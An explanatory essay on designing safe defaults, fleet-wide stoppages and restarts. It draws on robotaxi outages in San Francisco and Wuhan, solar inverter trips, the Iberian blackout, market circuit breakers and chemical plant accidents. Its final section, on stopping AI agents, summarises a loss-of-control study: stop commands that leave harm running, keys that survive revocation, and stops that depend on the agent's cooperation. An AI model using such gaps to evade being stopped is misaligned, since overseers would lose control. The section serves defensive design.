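Any system that waits for a person's answer needs a deadline and a default action if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe built software assistants that rescheduled meetings and handled other office tasks for a research group (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011). In their first design, the assistant either made a decision itself or handed it to the user and waited. This failed badly because a user who didn't reply could hold up everyone else.

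They replaced it with planned sequences. An assistant might ask its user whether they will attend a meeting, postpone the meeting if the user doesn't reply, and make the decision itself if the user still doesn't respond. Postponing inconveniences the other attendees but allows time for a better decision. One long postponement can be less disruptive than several short ones, so the assistant has to plan the sequence in advance.

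By the same reasoning, the system should stop waiting for a person when another minute is expected to add more harm than it prevents. Suppose the person has a 10% chance of answering in any given minute, and the answer would prevent 50 units of harm compared with the default. Another minute of waiting then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the hazard adds 1 unit of harm in the first minute, 2 in the second and so on, the system should stop waiting after about five minutes. A hold that halves this added harm extends the wait to about ten minutes. The deadline should come earlier if silence suggests that the person is away, and it must leave enough time to carry out the default.

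The default depends on which state is safe. A reactor's emergency cooling should continue, a warehouse robot can usually hold, and a car whose driver doesn't respond should begin its minimal risk manoeuvre. Silence should never count as permission for an action that needs approval. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents, follows this principle. Work that depends on a missing answer stays suspended while unrelated work continues, and after a time limit the question can go to a supervising agent. Before one agent waits for another, the system also checks that the second can reply without the first agent's work, because otherwise both could wait forever.

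The designer should also consider what happens if the default takes over while the person can still act, as the pilots apparently could when Garmin's Autoland landed their plane near Denver. The default did no harm there because an automatic landing was a reasonable response to the loss of cabin pressure whether or not the pilots could fly.

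## Plan for many units stopping at once

A robotaxi that stops at a junction to wait for a remote worker's answer delays a few drivers. If hundreds in one city do so on the same evening, they can hold up buses, ambulances and fire engines. Even when a default works well for one unit, its designer has to work out what happens when every unit follows it at once.

The harm can grow much faster than the number of stopped units, because people can usually get round the first few. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three routes to a patient, each with ten junctions, and each junction has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by a stalled car. If the stalls are independent, the chance that all three routes are blocked is about one in a million. With a hundred times as many stalled cars, the chance at each junction is 10%, and all three routes are blocked 28% of the time.

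Many units can stop at once because of a shared cause, such as a power cut, a bad software update, or the failure of a cloud platform or AI provider that all the units use. Separate faults rarely stop that many together.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected part of San Francisco during the blackout of 20 December 2025, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with state regulators. Those cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The county transportation authority seems to have counted each stop as a separate car when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

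In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves up to 64 stops where someone had to retrieve the car, and SFCTA counts at least 63.

A few of the stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for more crews. Another disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out after 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance was 40 minutes late. Staff asked the company to move the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when its field team would arrive.

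The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 p.m. and again five minutes later, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who needed it moved was on hold at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53. Between those times, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

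Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already on the street. The city linked stalled Waymos to seven blocked buses or other transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes.

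SFMTA concedes that its records can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. The records probably also omit many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. The stoppage count comes from Waymo, which has kept the locations and durations confidential. The evidence shows that the cars got in the way of emergency crews, but not how much worse they made the evening overall.

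### How the requests piled up

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, so some cars waited in the road for an answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

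An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars and 70 operators, and each operator needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the operators can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every half hour on average, which makes 100 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, requests will exceed 140 in only about one minute out of 16,000, so the staffing looks generous.

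In a blackout, each car asks twice as often and the rate rises to 200 a minute. The backlog after *t* minutes is then:

*(200 − 140) × t*

After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than eight minutes for a 30-second answer. Even if the rate then drops back to 100 a minute, the operators need another half hour to catch up. The example assumes a constant rate. In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, but it may hold up other cars that do.

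The company would need 100 operators just to keep pace with the questions during the blackout. If it instead programmed the cars to resolve 40% of the questions themselves, the rate would fall to 120 a minute, and the existing staff could avoid a lasting backlog.

Waymo has chosen something close to the second approach. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's director of product management, who told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage. Cars with this information no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. Waymo also says it has trained more hotline staff and set up a triage system for urgent problems.

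City officials were not satisfied and told the hearing that firefighters and police should not have to remove Waymo's cars. Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. A Waymo manager admitted that the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the company declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car or when it would have more, so nobody outside Waymo can check whether it would have enough next time.

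The change also deals with only one cause of simultaneous requests. Cyprus Mail quotes Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, as arguing that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as signals, so a rule for junctions with dark traffic lights would cover only part of the problem.

### The Wuhan stoppage

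On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people spending nearly two hours inside.

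The emergency contact channels failed too. One passenger pressed the help button several times and the system cut him off each time, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this account is right, the Wuhan cars did have a default that needed no answer from headquarters, but it was the wrong one for a ring road. A car that has lost only its data link can still see, steer and brake, so it could have driven to the next exit.

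A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to the commentary.

### California's emergency rules

Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic message declaring an area off limits. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet.

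If each of San Francisco's 31 calls had waited no more than 30 seconds, the total wait would have been at most about 16 minutes. That would have helped the dispatchers, but possibly not the ambulance crew, who needed the car to move. The two-minute rule has a similar gap. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as issuing "direction to its fleet", but a car stuck in a jam can't follow a direction to leave.

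San Francisco had such a jam three days after the rules took effect, when Fourth of July gridlock drained some Waymo cars' batteries. The same gridlock kept tow trucks from reaching some of the stalled cars, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

Lurie then asked the state to make companies pass tests before they deploy cars at scale. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), companies would have to show that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city, and cope with surges in traffic and demand.

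### Why solar plants used to disconnect so quickly

Electricity grids had a version of this problem long before robotaxis. A solar plant feeds the grid through inverters, which convert direct current from the panels into alternating current. Early American rules for small generators on local networks, published as IEEE 1547 in 2003, were written mainly to prevent "islanding", in which nearby solar panels keep a local line live after it loses its connection to the wider grid. A repair worker who assumes the line is dead can be electrocuted. The rules therefore required inverters to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency was abnormal.

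That was sensible when solar supplied very little power, because losing one small plant hardly affected the grid. But manufacturers used the same settings in large plants on the main transmission network. By 2017, large solar plants sometimes met 47% of demand in the area run by California's grid operator. A setting that disconnected all of them during a disturbance would remove power when the grid was already in trouble.

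On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a major power line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants still cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW, though the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces most of the loss to two settings:

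- About 700 MW tripped because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz. It never went below 59.867 Hz. The fault had briefly distorted the voltage wave, and these inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds, which is less than one full cycle of a 60 Hz supply.
- About 450 MW stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage had dropped more than 10% below normal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output.

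The second group was in effect on hold, and some manufacturers even called this ride-through. But while the hold lasts, a plant supplies no current, so the grid loses as much as it would if the plant had shut down.

The wording of the standard had contributed to the false trips. One of its tables listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz and below. This was meant to allow a plant to trip to protect its equipment, but manufacturers thought that tripping was required.

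The remedy was to require ride-through, which means staying connected and working through a short disturbance. The manufacturer whose inverters had produced the false readings agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, so that a distorted wave could pass. NERC recommended that inverters that pause their output restore it within five seconds. IEEE had already amended its standard in 2014 to permit ride-through, and the next revision required it.

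Fixing the equipment already in the field proved harder. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. Changing a poor default costs far more with a hundred thousand units installed than with a hundred. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more events in 2024. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 MW after protective equipment had cleared a fault normally.

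### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, power plants disconnecting from the grid helped cause a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal that left more than 50 million people without electricity. High voltage triggered the disconnections and, unlike the low frequency in California, it was real.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but raises or lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power, which kept the voltage down. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and pushed other plants over their limits.

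ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

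Only 24 seconds passed between the first row and the last. Spain had more equipment for absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch it on by hand, and about 42% of it was still off at 12:32.

The voltage limits also left very little room. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV at times, while most of Europe stops at 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Plants could be about to disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted range. Some plants tripped below the required limit, or tripped instantly when a short delay might have let a spike pass. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither monitor nor control, also disconnected.

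Automatic defences in both countries then disconnected customers, as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of power, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise their voltage.

The expert panel found no single cause, so better disconnection settings might not have prevented the blackout on their own. Its simulations suggest a larger reserve for controlling voltage could have prevented it. The panel recommends checking every plant's protection settings, requiring small solar systems to ride through high voltage, and automating the equipment that staff had switched by hand. It also wants operators to investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind but says the technology for the solutions already exists.

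Waiting five seconds is an excellent response to a false reading like the one in the Blue Cut fire. But ride-through has a limit when the voltage really is too high, because a plant that waits too long can damage its equipment. The grid therefore also needs a way to bring the voltage down.

### Pauses in financial markets

Stock exchanges sometimes stop all their traders at once on purpose, and the results depend heavily on how the stop is designed. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One large automated trader was selling E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, and buyers were disappearing. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report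 by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes at length.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own system, but regulators also reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, despite the pause, a second liquidity crisis hit individual shares from about 2:45.

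China introduced a much longer pause at the start of 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The mechanism closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, half an hour after trading began. The regulator suspended it that night, saying that "the negative effect is bigger than the positive one", according to FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness*.

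Investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find in a mathematical model that prices swing more as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and their market data support the model. The Chinese limits made this worse because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. The limits were also so low that they would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer alone, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

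Chinese shares fell that week partly for other reasons, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the comparison still favours short pauses with triggers that are hard to anticipate. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing a halt on how sharply prices are moving rather than on a fixed price level, and calculates that this would weaken the magnet effect.

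Owners and users of robotaxis and inverters might rush to act before a limit takes effect, although the machines themselves don't. For example, passengers who expect a robotaxi service to close might all book a ride home at the same time.

### Design rules for a fleet

Designers can stagger the limits so that units don't all stop at the same reading. Suppose 1,000 identical solar plants disconnect at 110% of normal voltage. A disturbance that raises the voltage to 111% disconnects them all. If the limits are spread evenly from 110% to 120%, the same disturbance disconnects only 100 plants. Say that losing those 100 raises the voltage by another half a point. Then 50 more disconnect, then 25, and the total approaches 200. If each round of disconnections causes *g* times as many in the next, the total is:

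*first round / (1 − g)*

This works only when *g* is below 1. If the limits run from 110% to 115%, each extra point of voltage disconnects 200 plants instead of 100, *g* rises from 0.5 to 1, and the cascade continues until every plant has disconnected. The limits therefore need to be far enough apart, and the lowest one needs to be well above the normal operating range. Units also shouldn't all move at once after a stop, which is why Waymo sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

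Each unit also needs a local default that works without a central answer, and the designer has to judge that default by what happens when the whole fleet uses it. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a car can either wait for confirmation or treat the junction as a four-way stop. Suppose confirmation prevents one collision in every 100,000 crossings. Over 7,000 crossings, it would prevent an average of 0.07 collisions, so waiting is hard to justify if it leaves cars blocking roads all over the city. If confirmation prevents one collision in every 1,000 crossings, it would prevent seven, and the company should keep the checks and withdraw cars sooner. An operator with millions of recorded trips should be able to estimate that rate.

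A message to the whole fleet can replace thousands of answers to individual cars, as Waymo's outage notice now does. But if the message is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. The operator should try new instructions on a few cars first and give each message an expiry time.

There should be enough reserve staff to handle the worst single cause that could stop many units at once, for which an average day is a poor guide. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Where that many staff would be too expensive, the company can reserve some for urgent cases. If 5% of the 200 requests a minute involve a car blocking an emergency vehicle, five staff can just about handle them, and eight could answer nearly all of them promptly. Without a separate queue, these requests would wait behind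 1,200 others.

The company can also reduce the number of cars on the road. In the example, each car requests help every 15 minutes during a blackout, so 70 operators can support at most 2,100 cars. The company should start parking the other 900 at the first sign of an outage, while the streets are still clear enough for them to reach parking.

Operators can use drills to check whether their emergency plans work. SFMTA wants companies to write plans that match the size of their fleets, test them with the city in tabletop and on-road exercises, and update them as the fleets grow. The Iberian panel recommends regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. Engineers can also test single units. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers played recordings of the distorted voltage into their inverters and found that one model reproduced the false frequency reading. A robotaxi company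 could cut the data link to a few dozen empty cars on a quiet night, see where they stop, and time how long its staff take to clear them.

Small incidents can serve as unplanned drills if someone follows up on them. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

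## Decide when and how to restart

After a plant or vehicle stops, its contents cool and set or go on reacting, its batteries run down, and the weather and traffic around it change. People may also start work on equipment they believe is safe. In March 2001, at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, workers began to open a tank of hot plastic 12 hours after an attempt to start the production unit. The plastic was still decomposing, and foam had set hard in the pipes and blocked the vent. The trapped gas blew the cover off and killed three people.

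The CSB, the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents, reports that incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 industry guidebook, which cites a 1992 survey of large property losses. The CSB also reports, citing a 2010 study, that half of all process safety incidents at refineries happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

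Both figures are old, and they are hard to reconcile. Suppose a refinery unit spends 5% of its time on such events. If half its incidents happen then, an hour of that time is 19 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. If it were only five times as dangerous, these events would account for about a fifth of incidents. The figures justify planning restarts carefully, but a designer shouldn't use either as the accident rate of a particular plant.

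The reason start-ups are dangerous is better established. According to CSB's *After Harvey*, a safety alert issued after the 2017 hurricane, staff have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures while many other jobs are going on and many automatic systems are under manual control. Every spurious trip therefore exposes the plant to the dangers of an extra start-up.

### The Anacortes coking drum

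On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power to an oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Its coking unit used tall drums to turn hot, tar-like oil into coke, a coal-like solid. Before opening a full drum, operators normally injected steam to drive off flammable vapour and open channels for cooling water. One drum was only about 7% full when the power failed. Power returned after two hours, and steam returned ten hours later. By then, oil had hardened in the feed pipe and blocked the steam's normal route.

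CSB's *Management of Change* describes a similar interruption in 1996. Staff cooled the part-filled drum with water, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for part-filled drums, but the refinery never completed them. In 1998 the supervisor therefore ruled out water and let the drum cool overnight.

The next morning, the exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool. Sensors on the outside of the drum read about 110°C, compared with 427°C for a typical full drum. The supervisor and operators met without an engineer and concluded that they could open the drum after injecting some steam.

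Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The time a solid mass takes to cool by conduction grows with the square of its thickness, so a lump ten times as thick stays hot about 100 times as long. The drum had stood for about 37 hours, but CSB found that it needed weeks to cool. Although nothing had forced the staff to decide that morning, the operator lowered the bottom cover, and hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. The staff had limited the number of people nearby and used breathing apparatus, but these precautions were meant to protect against toxic fumes, not fire.

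### The Pascagoula column

A chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, stopped feeding a 44-metre distillation column on 7 September 2002. About 4,500 litres of mononitrotoluene, which can decompose explosively when hot, stayed inside. On 22 September, operators closed the valves on the steam lines that heated the column. But the valves leaked. CSB's *Explosion and Fire* (2003) reports that in a later test, one valve let through more than 80 kg of steam an hour.

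The temperature at the base should have fallen to that of the surroundings, but it stayed above 149°C for the next five days. Staff could have detected the leak from that reading two weeks before the explosion, but nobody was monitoring it. The column cooled after 29 September, when the plant shut down its boilers for maintenance. On 5 October, staff restarted the boilers, and steam began to heat the column again.

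Tests indicated that the chemical could stand at 213°C for about 35 days before it began to heat itself, but for little more than a day at 234°C, so each rise of 4 or 5°C roughly halved the time available. By 13 October the base was above 232°C, and the column exploded. A six-ton piece flew about 335 metres and landed near a crude oil tank at the refinery next door. The explosion injured three workers.

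The column had temperature sensors but no temperature alarms. An operator silenced a high-level alarm the day before the explosion and took no further action. Another column at the plant processed the same chemical in batches and had an automatic heating cut-off. The company had studied the danger in the batch process in 1996 but had not applied the findings to the older process.

Plant staff had restarted the boilers and unknowingly reheated a column that everyone considered out of use. A restart plan therefore has to cover all stopped equipment connected to the equipment being restarted. A single closed valve is weak protection. CSB recommends closing two valves with an open drain between them, fitting a solid plate in the pipe, or disconnecting the equipment.

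### When a stopped car may move

A car at the roadside can also become more dangerous as it waits. According to Kröger and Brettin, whether the remote operator should leave it there, move it slowly elsewhere or return it to traffic depends on where and why it stopped.

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | After it reached its design limits or met something unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
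| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying with limping to an exit or rejoining traffic | Stay, unless the cause has passed and rejoining is safe enough |
| Lane on a slower road | Move aside, unless the fault makes moving riskier | Move aside slowly if the risk is acceptable |
| Side of a slower road | Stay and arrange recovery if the fault remains | Rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving the car adds risks. The operator may lose the connection halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay still may be confused when it pulls out. On a motorway, even a car that has recovered fully may be safer staying on the shoulder than joining fast traffic from a standstill. Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptable, but the operator still has to choose one.

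Regulations offer little help with that choice. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles let a car leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find no instructions for cases where the cause remains and someone has to remove the car. The rules are also vague about partial failures, such as when a car has lost its backup power but can still drive. Brettin and colleagues note that German law requires the remote operator to assess the situation after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the operator still needs criteria for that assessment.

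The gap may be wider for robotaxis, because Kröger and Brettin studied only private cars, and a shoulder with room for one stopped car may not have room for a fleet. The new UN regulation on automated driving will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft guidance, the rules don't specify how a car should reach its stopped condition or what that condition should be.

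### The restart procedure

The same six steps apply to a plant, a robot or a car:

1. Latch the stop.
2. Find the cause.
3. Check the present state.
4. Remove the cause.
5. Return in stages.
6. Watch for recurrence.

A latched stop stays in force until an authorised person resets it, even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal. Without a latch, a machine with failed cooling can repeatedly overheat, trip, cool down and restart. If each cycle takes 20 minutes, it restarts 24 times in eight hours, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident at each restart adds up to 2.4%. The latch should survive a power cut, and after a reset the machine should start only when it receives a separate command. Some systems need to resume by themselves. For example, a solar inverter that pauses during a brief grid fault should resume within seconds, because the grid depends on its output.

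Staff need the records from before and after the stop to find the cause, so they should save them before resetting anything. At Pascagoula, the control system lost power and then its hard drive during the shutdown, which left gaps in the temperature record. If nobody can find the cause, the team should assume it is still present and keep the system stopped, or restart it only in a degraded mode that would remain safe if the fault came back.

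The third step is to inspect the system again, because it may have changed since it stopped. After Hurricane Harvey, CSB told plants to look for floodwater trapped in insulation, displaced tanks, blocked drains and damaged instruments. New equipment needs testing too. In August 2008, after a long outage, a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, restarted a unit without testing and calibrating the equipment, which included a new control system, and a runaway reaction killed two people.

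Staff should measure the hazard as directly as they can. At Anacortes, they needed the temperature of the drum's core but had only that of its wall. Similarly, a car's remote operator usually relies mainly on the car's own sensors, which may be what failed, so someone may have to go and look. An AI agent also needs to check its surroundings again before resuming a half-finished task.

Clearing the alarm or bypassing the device that raised it does not remove the cause. CSB says staff must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a start-up. When the cause lies outside the system, such as heavy rain, the operator also has to judge whether it will soon return.

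Restarting in stages limits the harm if one of these checks was wrong. Under the EU rules, a person who takes over a fully automated vehicle after a minimal risk manoeuvre can drive it at no more than 6 km/h, unless the vehicle is also approved for normal manual driving. At that speed, a car that slows by 4 metres per second each second stops within about two metres, including the distance it travels during a one-second reaction time. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) adds a later stage in which the remote operator watches the car drive itself before it continues unmonitored.

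A Waymo car made a limited move of this kind in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, clearing its lane without going back into service. It had hit a nine-year-old who ran out between queuing cars. The car stopped in its lane almost at once, and the child, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator.

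Each stage has to last long enough for the old fault to reappear. If a fault takes two hours to reappear on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, a half-hour trial will reveal it only 22% of the time, compared with 95% for a six-hour trial. The team should also set a lower threshold for stopping during the trial than in normal operation, because a second stop from the same cause is strong evidence that the repair failed.

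### Pressure to restart and independent sign-off

A stopped plant loses money every hour, and the accident that a check would prevent may never happen. Suppose a six-hour check costs 60 units in lost production and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. If the accident would do 20,000 units of harm, the check prevents 160 units of harm on average, well over its cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, the check saves the company only 16 units on average, less than the 60 it costs. Customers and officials can add to the pressure to restart quickly. After Harvey, even CSB's warning about hasty restarts mentioned the need to avoid further delays in fuel production.

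The person who approves a restart should therefore not be responsible for meeting production targets, and should have the power to refuse. After a reactor exploded at a detergent plant in Baltimore in October 1998, the CSB argued that if the plant had required approval, a technical manager would have reviewed the plan for clearing a blockage and might have noticed its flaws. But the evidence that misleads the staff can also mislead the approver. At Anacortes, a manager who relied on the same cool flange could have agreed to open the drum.

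If two people each miss a dangerous condition once in 20 checks and they check independently, both will miss it once in 400. If the second person instead accepts the first person's answer half the time, both will miss it about once in 38. The second person should work from different evidence, such as a calculation of how long the drum needed to cool.

Approval also has to be specific. In Baltimore, a supervisor wanted the night shift to clear the blocked reactor with a short burst of steam. He left only a one-line instruction to use steam, so an operator applied it continuously, and the reactor exploded. A written release should state what may start, how far it may proceed and what would cancel the permission.

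The EU rules accept a car's own checks as sufficient even after an accident. Those checks are not enough for a car on hold after an unexplained contact. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had no hardware or software failure for a self-check to find, yet a pedestrian was underneath it. A remote worker should release such a car only when separate evidence, preferably from someone at the scene, shows that nobody is under or beside it.

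Human approval can fail too. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that there was no crash and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A month earlier, after similar incidents, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the update could not prevent a person from giving the wrong answer. Waiting for the bus to leave would have done little harm, so the car could have required a second confirmation before it moved.

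### The case for staying stopped

When the stopped state is safe and others can manage without the system, there is a strong case for leaving it stopped until someone understands the cause. Waiting preserves evidence and avoids the risks of start-up, and the team can usually restart later. At Anacortes, keeping one drum out of use for a few more weeks would have done far less harm than the accident that killed six people.

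The Pascagoula column had been out of production for five weeks when it exploded. The CSB recommends that operators keep monitoring the pressure and temperature of equipment on standby, and that their procedures state when to empty it. Emptying the column would have removed the hazard without restarting production. Similarly, a tow truck can move a car off a dangerous shoulder without the car having to drive. If towing isn't possible, the operator has to compare the risk of moving the car with the risk of leaving it there, and decide before the battery runs out or the traffic changes.

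## Stop an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as moving files, answering customers or paying invoices. An operator can end the program in a second, but other systems will still process any emails, payments and scheduled jobs it has already sent them.

### The parts that have to stop

The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the task, uses a tool such as a database or mail service to carry out the action the model proposes, and returns the result so that the model can propose the next step. The model, the program and the tools each need their own way of stopping.

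| Part | What may remain after the program ends | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Other agents using the same model | Cut the link between the agent and the model |
| Surrounding program | Processes and sub-agents it started | End those too |
| Credentials (passwords, access keys, open sessions) | Keys that still work | Revoke them, including stored copies |
| Tools | Requests they have already accepted | Block the agent's requests at the tool |
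| Jobs sent elsewhere | Queued emails, payments, scheduled jobs | Cancel each one from a list |

The last row depends on someone having kept the list. A commentary in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff who see no activity on their dashboard may wrongly think the problem is over.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps with methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. They studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, based on what real companies have published. With help from a language model, they produced about 250 scenarios in which control fails and grouped them into 35 types. In some, a stop command reaches the agent but the harm continues, because automated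 systems have already picked up the agent's output or processes it started are still running. In others, a stored key still works after staff have changed the permissions, or the command goes to the wrong agent. A stop that needs the agent's cooperation is also weak, since a frozen program can delay it indefinitely.

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If the agent stops after deleting some data but before writing the replacement, the data may be lost. If it stops while it has a shared database locked, nobody else may be able to use the database. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory and don't estimate how likely these failures are, but a designer can use the list to plan tests.

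### A migration stopped after 4,000 records

A company has an agent move 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. The agent moves 20 customers a minute and works on about 20 at a time. For each customer, it deletes the old record, writes the new one and sends a mail service a request to notify the customer. Before it began, it scheduled a job to wipe the old system at midnight.

After 4,000 customers, the new system returns a warning. It has room for only one address per customer and has been discarding the second. About 8% of customers have two addresses, so some 320 of the new records are incomplete. The operator has four options:

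| Response | Customer records | Work sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent | About 20 may be in neither system | Emails go out; the midnight job wipes the 6,000 not yet moved |
| Hold it | The 20 in progress finish; 6,000 stay where they are | Staff pause the emails and the midnight job |
| Let it finish | About 480 more lose an address | Runs as planned |
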